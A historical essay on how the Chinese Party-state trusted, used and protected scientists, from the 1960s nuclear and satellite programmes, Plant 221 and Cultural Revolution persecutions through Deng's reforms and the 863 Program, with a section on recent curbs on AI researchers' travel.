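*Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* explains that the bomb, missile and satellite programmes had to overcome the incentives of a planned economy. Superiors rewarded a factory or ministry for output they could easily see and count, so a manager had little reason to give good engineers or scarce metal to a project that might produce nothing for years. Only the top leaders were relatively free of this pressure.

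The commission probably secured cooperation mainly through its members' rank. A minister who wanted to keep his best materials for his own quota had to tell the premier and seven vice premiers, and could appeal above them only to Mao, who wanted the bomb. The Party's chain of command also helped. The Central Committee had addressed its July 1961 decision to the planning and economic commissions, the Organization Department and the leading Party members inside the ministries concerned. Such an order bound a minister as a Party member as well as an official.

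As a result, institutions that normally guarded their own resources divided the work. Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of CAS, recalled that the Academy worked with defence departments, industrial ministries and universities in fields from jet propulsion to special materials and fuels. For the satellite, CAS's work included orbits, power supply and antennas, while the posts ministry and the army jointly handled tracking.

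The commission left some decisions to the commanders at the test site, within limits that Zhou set. *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), sent five days before the first nuclear test, sets out the final arrangements. The commanders would choose the day and hour between 15 and 20 October, according to the weather, and report back. Zhou would confirm this in code over a secure telephone line. He put the General Staff in charge of air defence and made the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, responsible for secrecy.

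### How the hydrogen bomb theorists worked

The hydrogen bomb project shows most clearly how much the scientists could decide. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which releases far more energy, and the Chinese had to work out how to do this largely by calculation. The physicist Hui Zhang (2024) reconstructs the project from Chinese memoirs and biographies in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*.

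Work on the hydrogen bomb began well before the atomic bomb was ready. Liu Jie had asked the head of the Soviet expert team how the two weapons differed, got no satisfactory answer and concluded that Moscow would never share the secret. In December 1960, he and Qian Sanqiang, by then his deputy minister, set up a separate theory group at Qian's institute to avoid distracting the atomic bomb designers. The physicist Yu Min joined the next month. The group grew to nearly 40 people and spent four years on preliminary questions.

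The leaders became impatient once the atomic bomb had worked. In November 1964 Zhou asked Liu when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu said three to five years, and Zhou replied that five was too long. Mao thought even three was too long. On 3 February 1965 Liu's ministry set 1968 as the target, partly because meeting it would make China the fastest of the nuclear powers, and the commission approved it the next day. By then the ministry had merged Yu's group with the bomb designers. A deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, visited the theorists every week to urge them on.

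The theorists also needed information that the Party denied to nearly everyone else. With special permission from the ministry, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. They found only one sentence about a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller. The search was useless, but it shows how the Party loosened a control for a small group without changing the rule for the public.

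After five months the theorists had produced only evidence that their models would not work. The ministry accepted this and gave the commission a revised plan that would approach the goal in two steps and allow a heavier bomb at first. Scientists could therefore change the plan by reporting a negative result, though the leadership still wanted the weapon by 1968.

In September 1965 Yu and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use a computer. They worked in shifts around the clock for nearly 100 days and checked the results by hand because the machine was unreliable. Yu's superiors had told him to improve the interim design. He believed it could never lead to a true hydrogen bomb, and he spent much of his time looking for the general principle instead. In early November the calculations confirmed his view.

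Nobody punished Yu for departing from his assignment. The group's leaders gave him a team to develop his idea while the others continued the official task. Deng Jiaxian, the head of the theoretical division, flew to Shanghai, went through the calculations and approved the idea. In December most of the specialists at a planning meeting in Qinghai supported it, and Liu Xiyao immediately made it the main line of work, keeping the old design as a backup. Yu later said that this quick decision had saved the programme from delay by the Cultural Revolution, which began a few months later.

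*Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* finds the same pattern elsewhere in the weapons programmes. Leaders gave scientists considerable freedom to try new techniques, even when this clashed with Mao's hostility to elites, and often had competing designs developed in parallel. But the ministry and the commission decided what to build, and scientists chose only how to build it. A scientist with a better idea needed officials to provide staff, computer time and a test.

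Within those limits the scientists sometimes pushed harder than their superiors. In January 1967 Peng Huanwu, a senior theorist, guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year. The designers brought their own test forward from October to July, and "being ahead of France" became their slogan. The slogan also calmed the quarrels that the Cultural Revolution had begun to cause among them.

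### The results

The programme met its main goals within sixteen years of the 1955 decision. The yields below, mostly from Reed, are in kilotons. One kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.

| Date | Event | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic bomb, on a steel tower | 22 kilotons |
| 27 October 1966 | First missile with a live nuclear warhead | 12 kilotons |
| 28 December 1966 | Test of the hydrogen bomb principle at reduced yield | 122 kilotons |
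| 17 June 1967 | First full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 3,300 kilotons |
| 24 April 1970 | First satellite in orbit | – |

By Reed's count, China took 32 months to get from its first atomic bomb to a full hydrogen bomb. Britain took 62 months, the Soviet Union 75, the United States 86 and France 103.

China had some advantages as a latecomer, including knowing that such a bomb was possible. Its designers started from a Soviet model that later proved a dead end, so Hui Zhang's claim that China succeeded without foreign help is slightly too strong. Reed suspects that Yu drew on foreign intelligence and on signs from other countries' tests. He also reports that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied on the American bomb project for the Soviet Union, tutored Qian in East Germany in July 1959. The evidence for that meeting is thin, and the Chinese also tried and discarded the one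 idea that Zhang thinks Fuchs may have influenced.

The rest of the Twelve-Year Plan went less well. By 1963 officials believed that 50 of the 57 tasks had met their goals for 1962, but recognised that those goals reflected the state of the art in the 1940s. Mobilisation brought China close to the leading powers in the few fields where its leaders concentrated their effort. The bomb's success gave its scientists lasting influence, and in 1986 four veterans of the programme proposed the 863 Program to Deng Xiaoping.

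### What the scientists gained and accepted

Weapons scientists lived well by Chinese standards. Wei Shijie, a physicist who joined the programme in 1964, describes salaries several times those of physicists outside it, and access to Maotai, a tightly rationed liquor. His account is an autobiographical novel. Zhao warns against reading every detail as history, but finds that its core events match the available records.

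In return they accepted isolation. The main weapons base, Plant 221, stood on a grassland in Qinghai province about 11,000 feet above sea level and disappeared from Chinese maps after 1958. The Independent's *Plant 221* reports that as many as 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived there at its peak. Entry required a pass, and a herder whose family supplied the base with meat and milk remembered that people could not talk about it. Many of the staff's children grew up in such closed communities and went into the same work, in line with a slogan about devoting first one's youth, then one's whole life and then one's descendants.

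Secrecy also deprived the scientists of a reputation among other scientists. In 1990 Chinese weapons specialists showed their laboratories to Danny Stillman, an intelligence official from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Reed thinks they most likely did so because they simply wanted scientific respect after decades without recognition.

The scientists also worked under military direction. The designers belonged to a civilian ministry, but Marshal Nie had overall charge and the army recorded and analysed the tests. In exchange, the scientists were protected for a time, but after 1966 that protection failed even at Plant 221, where radicals persecuted most of the senior staff.

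### Others who paid

Some of the people harmed by the programme had no part in the bargain. Tibetan and Mongolian herders had grazed the Qinghai grassland for centuries. In 1958, officials wanted the land for Plant 221. Herders in many parts of the province were then rebelling against the confiscation of their animals under the Great Leap Forward, and the officials feared spies and saboteurs near the base.

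Yin Shusheng, a police officer who investigated the clearances in 1963, later published his findings. Officials imprisoned about 700 herders on charges of joining counter-revolutionary gangs, and 17 died under interrogation. Guards then marched as many as 9,000 people off the land. Families had about a day to prepare, and each could take only a few yaks. Hundreds of people died on the way, after beatings and other abuse.

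According to the museum at the site, however, the herders moved voluntarily and the government rewarded them with thousands of sheep. Yin's version is more credible. He had investigated the case as an official, he accepted that the plant required resettlement, and survivors separately told an ethnic Mongolian researcher of similar treatment. His superiors ignored his report, and he could not publish his account until 2012.

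China kept spending lavishly on the programme through the famine, and between 1965 and 1979 the programme reportedly took up more than half of the country's budget for defence research and development.

The harm from radiation is harder to measure. The Japanese professor Takada Jun estimated that fallout from China's large atmospheric tests killed at least 190,000 people. Zhao thinks this figure should be much lower because, according to Hui Zhang's research, the largest bombs exploded at heights of about 2,000 metres or more, where they would have produced far less fallout than bursts on the ground. The soldiers who served at the test site are a clearer case. Their commanders never told them of the radiation risks, probably to preserve secrecy. When many of them later sought medical care, the authorities silenced them, treating their public appeals as a threat to stability.

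## Political trust and scientists trained abroad

Most of the leaders of the bomb, missile and satellite programmes had studied in countries the Party regarded as hostile. In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Their places of study show how much the programmes relied on foreign training.

| Place of study | Scientists honoured in 1999 |
|---|---|
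| United States (10) | Chen Nengkuan, Deng Jiaxian, Guo Yonghuai, Qian Xuesen, Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Wang Xiji, Wu Ziliang, Yang Jiachi, Zhu Guangya |
| Britain (5) | Cheng Kaijia, Huang Weilu, Peng Huanwu, Wang Daheng, Yao Tongbin |
| Germany (2) | Wang Ganchang, Zhao Jiuzhang |
| France (1) | Qian Sanqiang |
| Soviet Union (1) | Sun Jiadong |
| China only (4) | Chen Fangyun, Qian Ji, Yu Min, Zhou Guangzhao |

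Eighteen of the 23 had studied in the West. This count is based on universities attended, so it misses anyone who only worked abroad. It also covers only the leaders whom a later government chose to honour, not the thousands of people who worked under them. Returnees were also prominent in civilian science. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010) cites an estimate that 2,000 scientists came back between 1949 and 1956. CAS took in 129 returned students in those years, and 109 of them reached senior rank, filling a quarter of its senior posts.

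Many had gone to some trouble to be in China. After the Korean War began, the United States barred about 5,000 Chinese students from going home, and some got around the ban by travelling through a third country. American forces in Japan held the physicist Zhao Zhongyao for more than a month on his way back with parts for a particle accelerator. Qian Sanqiang was already in Beijing and declined when the Nationalist government sent for him to retreat to Taiwan. The Party often did not treat such choices as proof of loyalty.

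### Trust, use and protection

The Party trusts a scientist when its officials believe the person is loyal and so give them secrets or authority with little supervision. It uses a scientist when it needs their skill, whatever it thinks of their loyalty. It protects a scientist when it stops other people, such as activists or local officials, from harming them. These often go together, but they don't have to.

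The physicist Wang Ganchang had earned his doctorate in Berlin. In April 1952, while scientists were confessing their faults in the Thought Remolding campaign, the authorities sent him on a secret mission to the Korean front, where Chinese forces suspected that the Americans had fired small atomic shells. Wang checked shell fragments with a Geiger counter and found no increase in radioactivity. The state needed a nuclear physicist to investigate, so it trusted him with a military secret even as it publicly questioned the loyalty of scientists like him.

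By Wang's account, Mao generally thought the state should use scientists from the old educated class but not fully trust them until it had reformed their thinking. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, thought this would not work. At a conference on how to assess the politics of missile scientists, he told the Party committee, "If you ask them to do the work you have to trust them." He reportedly lost sleep over complaints that local Party committees treated scientists like technicians and sent them to do farm labour. Under his Fourteen Points of 1961, the Party was to trust scientists politically and guarantee them five full days of research in a six-day working week.

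Nie argued on practical grounds that a designer who must clear each step with a suspicious Party secretary will work slowly and may hide mistakes. But the trust came from Nie and a few colleagues, and it lasted only while they had the power to enforce it. When radicals attacked Nie between 1967 and 1969, one of their charges was "blind trust" in experts. In a self-criticism to Mao, he admitted that he had done more to unite with scientists and encourage them than "to educate and criticize them".

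### How political vetting worked

The Party routinely used political vetting to decide whom to trust. Vetting usually began with an autobiography, in which the candidate listed relatives, teachers, friends, employers and past political memberships, and named people who could confirm the details. Party personnel officers compared this account with the personnel file and with earlier autobiographies, looking for gaps and contradictions. They could write to former workplaces and home villages, or send investigators. The Party committee then recorded a conclusion, which stayed in the file. A landlord or capitalist family, relatives overseas and old ties to the Nationalists counted against a candidate.

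Senior returnees were likely to do badly in political vetting. Many had worked in institutions under the Nationalist government and then spent years abroad, where Party investigators could not question witnesses. An investigator who could not confirm what someone had done in Pasadena in 1947 could only record a doubt. The state could still employ the person, but the doubt stayed in the file, where anyone who later opened it could use it.

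The Party kept watching people after they had passed vetting. In *The Agony of Jinyintan*, Yin Shusheng (2021), the police officer who investigated the clearance of herders around Plant 221, the Qinghai weapons plant, writes that the plant had its own secret police bureau and that soldiers guarded every building. By his account, staff could not discuss their work with other units, and some units had to take separate routes to their worksites. Only a few leaders and experts had passes to move freely. Censors opened incoming and outgoing letters, perhaps without the writers' knowledge. People who let slip a secret, usually by accident, could face dismissal, a labour camp or criminal punishment.

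These rules applied to everyone at the plant, whatever their background. By limiting the harm any one disloyal person could do, they let the Party use people it had doubts about. But they could not prevent every leak. Yin recalls that American intelligence learned of the first bomb test beforehand from a spy satellite.

### Four careers

Qian Xuesen came closest to having the Party's full trust. He had taught at the California Institute of Technology, advised the US Air Force and questioned the German rocket designer Wernher von Braun for the Americans, all of which gave the Party strong grounds for suspicion. But the US government had detained him as a suspected Communist before letting him leave in 1955, which probably helped him in Beijing because it made it hard to accuse him of working for Washington. Wang writes that China launched its missile programme in large part because he had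 returned. Even so, rebels in the missile ministry ousted him and other leaders in January 1967, and it was several months before Premier Zhou Enlai reversed their removal.

Qian Sanqiang at first seemed just as secure. In April 1949, before it had founded the new state, the Party gave him 50,000 US dollars in cash to buy nuclear equipment on a planned trip to Paris, where he had trained. He joined the Party in 1954 and became a deputy minister in the nuclear industry. During the Cultural Revolution, the authorities sent him to the countryside for "re-education". Their suspicion concerned a 1946 conference of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, which he had attended in a Nationalist delegation. Neither his long association with the Party nor his work on its most secret projects protected him. After Mao's death he returned to senior posts.

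Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a doctorate from the University of Birmingham, returned to China from West Germany in September 1957 and ran the institute that developed materials for missiles. By 1968 two factions were fighting for control of the missile ministry. Yao's faction was mainly scientists and engineers, and the other was mainly office staff and manual workers. On 8 June members of the rival faction beat him to death at his home. The state had failed to protect him, but no leader in Beijing had ordered the killing or decided that he was disloyal. In 1979 a court sentenced two of the attackers to 15 and 12 years in prison.

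Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist trained in Berlin, had led the satellite project since 1958. Red Guards, the young activists of the Cultural Revolution, persecuted him, and he killed himself in October 1968, eighteen months before the satellite reached orbit.

All four had trained in the West, so their training alone cannot explain why one kept his position and two died. Qian Ji, who had drafted the plan for the satellite launch, had studied only in China, yet activists branded him a reactionary academic authority too, according to the news site Space War. Scientists with foreign degrees were easier to accuse, especially of spying. Whether an accusation ended a career seems to have depended more on who controlled the workplace and whether Zhou stepped in quickly enough.

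### The exemption of August 1966 and Zhou's list

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to purge the Party of people he thought were leading China away from socialism. A Party circular of 16 May called for attacks on "academic authorities" and on reactionary views in the theory of natural science. On 8 August the Central Committee issued the Sixteen Points, the campaign's main charter, which included an exemption for scientists.

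The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* (1969) quotes the clause and links it to the nuclear weapons programme. The clause called for "special care" towards scientists and technical staff who had made contributions, and for helping them gradually change their outlook. But it covered only those who were patriotic, worked energetically, did not oppose the Party or socialism, and had no "illicit relations with any foreign country".

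In 1957 the exemption was an instruction to the officials who ran the campaign on how to treat scientists. In 1966 Mao set students and workers against the officials, so the people who accused a scientist often also decided whether that scientist was patriotic. The condition about foreign relations was especially dangerous for returnees, because nearly all of them had foreign teachers, former colleagues or letters, and the clause did not define which relationships were illicit.

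The clause protected few people at CAS. Wang reports that 131 of its 170 senior scientists in the Beijing area came under attack. One was the vice president Wu Youxun, who had come close to suicide in 1952. Across the Academy, 106 scientists died as a result of political repression. In Shanghai, activists beat or tortured hundreds of people over an invented anti-communist conspiracy supposedly dating from the Nationalist years, and killed some of them.

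Zhou's list began instead with an attack on Zhang Shizhao, an elderly scholar and politician. Red Guards ransacked his home on the night of 29 August 1966, and he wrote to Mao. Mao told Zhou to protect him, and the next day Zhou began drafting a list of others to protect. It eventually named thirteen people, including Soong Ching-ling, the widow of the republic's founder Sun Yat-sen, and several generals who had come over from the Nationalists. Guo Moruo, the president of CAS, was on it, but he was a writer and historian. The people named mattered to the Party's claim to represent the whole nation, and none of them designed weapons.

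The list also covered certain ranks, including ministers and vice ministers, so it could have included a few scientists who held high office. Some accounts credit it with protecting Qian Xuesen. Qian Sanqiang had also been a vice minister. If he still held the post, the list should have covered him, but he was sent to the countryside anyway.

Zhou drew up the list almost two years before Yao's murder, although some accounts say the murder prompted it. The murder did prompt Zhou to order armed protection for several hundred scientists and engineers in the weapons programmes in June 1968. He and Nie had already moved the Academy's weapons-related institutes under military control to keep them out of the turmoil, but it had spread to the army too. The guards offered more protection than the clause or the list had, because they did not depend on the accusers' restraint. Zhao Jiuzhang still died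 four months after the order.

### The persecutions at Plant 221

The plant in Qinghai had one of the worst purges in Chinese science, even though it was remote, heavily guarded and produced the weapons that Mao wanted. Those conditions should have made it the easiest place to protect.

The fullest figures come from Wang Jingheng, who wrote about the plant in the Chinese history magazine *Yanhuang Chunqiu*. He counted more than 4,000 staff persecuted in the purge by September 1971. More than 310 of them were left permanently disabled, more than 40 killed themselves, and five were executed. Wei Shijie, the physicist who worked in the explosives workshop, gave similar numbers in the report carried by The Independent. He said officials had detained and interrogated about 4,000 people, and about 50 were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide. He also said he saw interrogators club Qian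 Jin, one of the plant's top scientists, who died a few days later.

The two accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent. Wei could have read the article, or both men could have drawn on the same internal review. The museum at the site does not mention the deaths, and former officials have urged Wei not to dwell on them. The figures are still credible as rough estimates, since they come from named writers, one of them a witness, and put the dead in the dozens rather than the thousands. If the plant was at its peak of 30,000 people, about one in eight was persecuted.

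Wang concludes that the only scientists spared the worst of the violence were those on the nuclear weapons projects. The Qinghai figures suggest this needs qualifying. He may be right if only deaths are counted. CAS had about 25,000 scientists and engineers in 1966 and 106 deaths, or about one in 230, compared with about one in 600 at the plant. But the plant's workforce total includes guards and labourers, so if most of the dead were technical staff, the difference could disappear.

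Both protections had gaps at Plant 221. Zhou's list covered national figures and high officials, and very few of the 4,000 can have been either. The clause in the Sixteen Points excluded people with illicit foreign ties. According to The Independent, the whole plant became politically suspect after the break with Moscow because Soviet advisers had helped choose the site and begin the work. A workshop worker who had never left China could therefore be accused of foreign ties, a charge that elsewhere would have fallen mainly on returnees.

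Secrecy probably made matters worse. The authorities had cut the staff off from outsiders and opened their mail, and their families did not know where they worked. The plant's security officers were trained to look for spies. Zhang Shizhao could write to Mao the morning after Red Guards broke into his house, but an engineer on the Qinghai grassland had no such way to reach him.

### How the weapons work continued

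China tested a hydrogen bomb in December 1968, held its first underground nuclear test in September 1969 and put a satellite into orbit in April 1970. *Northwest Nuclear Weapons Research and Design Academy*, a facility guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Qinghai complex as China's main weapons factory until the early 1970s, so the plant was still building warheads while officials interrogated its staff.

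Timing explains part of this. The theorists had settled the principle of the hydrogen bomb before the Cultural Revolution began, and after the test of June 1967 much of the remaining work was refining and producing a known design. Zhou also had to keep only a fairly small core of people at work, and several hundred under guard may have been enough. He and Nie set up the China Academy of Space Technology for the satellite. Some of the accused also kept working. Qian Ji, officially labelled a reactionary, continued to write up his research while ill in bed.

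Both radicals and moderates also wanted the weapons. The official news agency presented the December 1968 test as a gift to the coming Party congress. A faction that stopped such a test would have deprived the congress of an achievement to celebrate, so rivals had reason to fight over who ran the programme rather than whether it should exist.

The persecution still did harm, and nobody knows how much sooner later weapons would have been ready if Yao and Qian Jin had lived. China's official history of its nuclear industry, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), covers the period after the first test in a chapter titled "Obviating Interference and Advancing From Victory to Victory". The tests were victories, but "interference" greatly understates what happened in Qinghai.

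The damage was clearer in the training of future scientists. Zhou could keep existing teams working by posting soldiers to guard them, but that did not train their successors, and universities had stopped normal teaching. The CIA counted 650 publications open to subscribers inside China in 1966 and 58 in 1968. It judged the harm to research and training considerable, though it admitted that outsiders' assessments were "semi-educated guesswork".

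### Returnees and AI researchers since 2008

The Party has since gone back to recruiting scientists from abroad, on a larger scale and with more money. In 2008 its Organization Department launched the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered posts, funding and laboratories in China to researchers working overseas. From 2018, American investigations of people in the plan made taking part a liability, and Chinese officials stopped publicising it.

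Unlike the returnees of the 1950s, many of these recruits can leave again. A physicist who came home in 1955 had nowhere else to go if a political campaign began, but an AI researcher with a Stanford doctorate can often get another job in California. The Party therefore has more to lose by treating these recruits harshly, and it also has a new reason to worry about them.

Reported travel limits suggest that the party worries about AI researchers going abroad. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away confidential information and that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Further reports in 2025 and 2026 described limits on the travel or passports of AI researchers and company founders.

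Such a limit is ambiguous evidence of distrust. The authorities may fear leaks, which implies that they do not fully trust the traveller's discretion, or they may want to protect someone valuable from an American arrest, or both. The limits also seem to depend more on what a person knows now than on where they studied, so they look more like the rules at Plant 221 than like a judgment on someone's past.

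Secret work would test the Party's trust in AI researchers more severely. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), Irene Zhang notes that China has a limited number of star AI researchers, who form a close circle, and that many have overseas experience. She thinks Beijing is "probably wary" of using some of them to build secret systems but arguably has no alternative. She imagines officials partly absorbing an existing company, with researchers vetted and made to surrender their passports before working for the government. Unlike the reported limits, this scenario is hypothetical. Her reasoning is much the same as Nie's in 1961, when the state also had few people who could do the work.

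### The removals of March 2026

Senior weapons scientists can still fall from favor suddenly. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering quietly deleted three members from its website, according to Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). They were Wu Manqing, a former general manager of a state military electronics group; Wei Yiyin, a missile guidance expert and former deputy general manager of a state missile company; and Zhao Xiangeng, a former head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory. Liu Cangli, who succeeded Zhao at the laboratory, had already been removed in a similar way.

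Corruption is at least as likely an explanation for this as a return to the distrust of the 1960s. All three men had been executives in an industry with large secret budgets, and Xi's anti-corruption drive has reached deep into military procurement since 2023. Political distrust concerns a person's loyalty, contacts and views, so unlike a corruption inquiry into money and contracts, it can fall on a scientist who has never signed a contract. A deleted name does not show whether corruption or distrust was the reason, and even a published charge might not, because the Party's discipline inspectors often accuse the same official of both bribery and disloyalty.

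Qian Sanqiang's accusers used his attendance at a 1946 conference against him. Nothing comparable has emerged about Wu, Wei or Zhao Xiangeng, so their removal is weak evidence that the Party has again begun to distrust scientists for their foreign ties.

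## Deng's reforms and the authority of experts in the 863 Program

Under Mao, weapons scientists had depended on Zhou Enlai and Nie Rongzhen for protection, and in the end on armed guards. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping tried to settle the terms on which all scientists worked for the Party. He chose delegation, with the Party setting the goal and experts choosing the projects and methods. The bomb designers had worked in a similar way, but only in secret and because a few leaders favoured them. Deng extended this approach to ordinary research institutes in 1978, and in 1986 he approved the 863 Program, a national high-technology plan in which experts made most of the technical decisions.

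Delegation covers only technical questions. An expert with the authority to pick a robot design may still have no more right than anyone else to criticise the Party.

### The speech of March 1978

In his *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*, Deng (1978) started from Marx's view that science was one of the productive forces. He reasoned that the people who did it were therefore workers, and that the overwhelming majority of China's intellectuals were "part of the working class itself". Zhou had said much the same in 1956 and 1962, but Mao had disagreed. Hua Guofeng still held the top Party post in March 1978, but Deng soon became the dominant leader, so nobody above him could withdraw the label.

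He also narrowed the charge that had ruined the "white experts" of 1958. Only people who opposed the Party and socialism could be called white, and hard work in a laboratory was a sign of being red. Scientists with a bad family background or awkward connections were to be judged mainly by their own attitudes, conduct and contributions. Scientists were also to have at least five-sixths of their working time for professional work, the same share Nie had promised in 1961.

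Deng wanted the director of each institute to take overall responsibility "under the leadership of the Party committees". That leadership would be mainly political. The committee would approve plans, place staff and supply the laboratories, and it could check on the research but should not take it over. Deng wanted directors to have "a free hand" in technical work, and he wanted the committee to trust scientists' judgement of papers, plans, results and one another's competence. He explained that Party officials did not understand many things in scientific work, and he offered to serve as the scientists' "director of support services".

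Deng's most useful change was probably to have the Party judge its committees mainly by whether their institutes produced results and trained people. This gave a Party secretary a reason to leave a productive physicist alone. But the committees still assigned staff, so directors could act freely only as long as they kept their jobs.

Seven years later, in *The Reform of the System For Managing Science and Technology*, Deng (1985) told another science conference that the controversy over intellectuals' class status was over. That same month, the CIA's *China's Science and Technology Reforms* (1985) still listed interference by Party officials and "lingering suspicion of intellectuals" among the weaknesses of Chinese research. Both accounts could be true, because many local officials still behaved as before although Deng had settled the doctrine.

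### The funding reform of 1985

The Central Committee's decision of 13 March 1985 addressed a different problem, that research seldom reached factories. Ministries had given institutes an annual budget whether or not anyone used their results, and administrators could hand those results to factories free of charge. According to the main points printed in Beijing Review (1985), the decision divided research by type of funding.

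| Kind of research | Source of money after the reform |
|---|---|
| Major projects in state plans | State budget, with trials of bidding and contracts |
| Technology development, and applied research with quick practical benefits | Contracts, sales of technology, consulting and joint ventures, while the state gradually cut operating funds |
| Basic research and some applied research | Science foundations that chose among applications by peer review |
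| Medicine, disaster control and other public services | Continued state funds |

According to the CIA, institutes in the second group were to support themselves within three to five years. Institutes could now decide their own plans, spending, staffing and structure within the law. Project leaders could choose their teams, and scientists could consult in their spare time and keep the fees. Higher authorities still appointed the directors, but the printed summary describes directors as taking "overall responsibility" and omits the phrase about Party committees that Deng had attached in 1978.

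The state had begun to steer research with money as well as orders. Institutes that could sell their work gained real independence from their ministries, while theorists without customers depended on grants. The CIA expected resistance from basic researchers, Party officials inside the institutes, and CAS staff who might lose the Academy's prestige. The Academy's president wanted to shed between one and two thirds of its 118 institutes. Change was slow, and in early 1987 the State Council admitted that research and production were still disconnected and that the basic structure was untouched.

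Deng did not see these changes as a political opening. Two weeks after the decision, he told a Japanese visitor that China might expand its open policies further, but its leaders were perfectly clear about whether to expand them "beyond the point of control".

### The letter of March 1986

The 863 Program began with a private conversation. According to Kankanews, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited the optics specialist Wang Daheng one night in February 1986, and the two talked until morning about China's lack of a high-technology plan. Liu (2019) explains in *863计划* ("The 863 Program") that the United States had announced its "Star Wars" missile defence programme, European countries had started a joint research programme, Eureka, and Japan had a ten-year science policy.

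Chen and Wang wrote to Deng with the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the space engineer Yang Jiachi. All four were veterans of the weapons and satellite programmes. They asked the state to follow foreign advances closely, without aiming to overtake other countries, using the people and money it could spare. They argued that if China waited ten or fifteen years until it was richer, it would miss its chance, and that nobody would sell it truly new technology.

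The letter, dated 3 March, reached Deng outside the normal channels, through his son-in-law Zhang Hong, who was Wang Daheng's assistant. On 5 March Deng wrote on it that officials should decide without delay. His speed shows how much he respected these four men, but most scientists could not reach him through a member of his family.

After Deng approved the idea, the State Council spent six months turning it into a plan, holding seven meetings and consulting more than 200 experts. The outline of 18 November 1986 covered 15 projects in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, advanced defence technology, automation, energy and new materials. Officials added marine technology in 1996. Deng told the planners to combine military and civilian work but put civilian work first. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), China's modern biotechnology industry had produced nothing as late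 as 1980, and biologists were surprised to see their field head the list.

Chinese accounts often present the budget as a sign of Deng's boldness. Wang Ganchang had hesitantly suggested 200 million yuan a year, and the leadership approved 10 billion for a programme of about fifteen years. Kankanews compares the 10 billion to one-twentieth of all government spending that year, which sets a multi-year total against a single year's spending. The state also seems to have spent less than it promised. In 2001 an official at the science ministry put total spending over the first fifteen years at 5.7 billion yuan (CERNET, 2001). That averages 380 million a year, nearly double Wang's figure but still modest for seven fields.

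### How experts chose and reviewed projects

Zhu Guangya, a physicist who had helped lead the bomb project, was in overall charge. Each field had a commission of experts, which sat above expert groups for the main topics. Their work in automation is the best documented, because the members described it in a Chinese newspaper in March 1990. JPRS, an American government translation service, published the articles in *Science & Technology China* (1990).

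The automation experts concentrated on intelligent robots and computer-integrated manufacturing, which links a factory's design, production and management through shared data. The expert group talked to seven or eight government departments to find out who would use the robots. It then settled on five models of three types: robots for precise assembly, underwater robots that worked without a cable, and robots for hostile environments. The departments that wanted the robots helped pay for most of them.

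The manufacturing project went through more formal stages:

- In June 1987 specialists began a feasibility study for an experimental factory system.
- The project passed a state evaluation in March 1988, and after comparing candidates the planners placed it at Tsinghua University in Beijing.
- The team finished the overall design in May 1989 and signed contracts with other institutions for hardware and software.
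- In November 1989 a meeting in Shenyang reviewed and approved the goals of the whole automation field for the year 2000.

By early 1990 nearly 250 technical staff from 11 institutions were working on the system. The programme's work on artificial intelligence served the same two topics. The computer scientist Zhang Bo described his colleagues' research on how robots could plan their actions, model their surroundings and interact with people. He wrote that China still lagged behind other countries in the field.

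The people who ran the programme wrote these accounts, which mention no rejected proposals or quarrels. Relying on experts also created conflicts of interest, because in a country with few specialists, the people best able to judge a proposal were often the ones who stood to receive the money. Jiang Xinsong, the chief scientist for automation, directed a robotics institute in Shenyang, and the programme's network of robotics laboratories centred on that city, though it may well have been the right place.

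The arrangement was still in place after the State Council renewed the programme in April 2001. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, says that expert committees supervised whole fields and gave advice, while panels for narrower subjects made the technical decisions and managed the projects. The ministry added that it was also developing the government's own role in decisions, which meant officials could take back some of the authority they had given the experts.

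### Whether political control loosened

In these years the Party relaxed its control over scientific ideas far more than its control over posts and organisations. Three political crises tested whether this difference would hold.

The first began in October 1983, when Deng called for a struggle against "spiritual pollution". The targets were mainly writers and theorists, especially those who argued that socialism, like capitalism, could alienate people. Local officials soon extended the campaign to long hair and Western clothes. Under Mao, such a campaign would very likely have spread to the research institutes. This time Fang Yi, who headed the State Science and Technology Commission, kept it out of science, and other leaders kept it out of the countryside. Premier Zhao Ziyang and the Party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, worried that it would harm the economy, and it had faded by early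 1984. Scientists had again received an exemption, but this one covered all of science, and the officials in charge enforced it.

The case of the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi shows the limits of this protection. The Party had expelled him after the Anti-Rightist Campaign and readmitted him after Mao died. By 1986 he was vice president of the University of Science and Technology of China, which belonged to CAS, and was telling students around the country that democracy was their right rather than a gift from their leaders. In December, a month after the State Council issued the 863 outline, students at his university marched for freer elections, and the protests spread to other cities. Deng personally called for Fang's expulsion. In January 1987 the Party expelled him, and the authorities removed him and the university's president from their posts. Hu Yaobang lost his post that month, partly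 for being too lenient.

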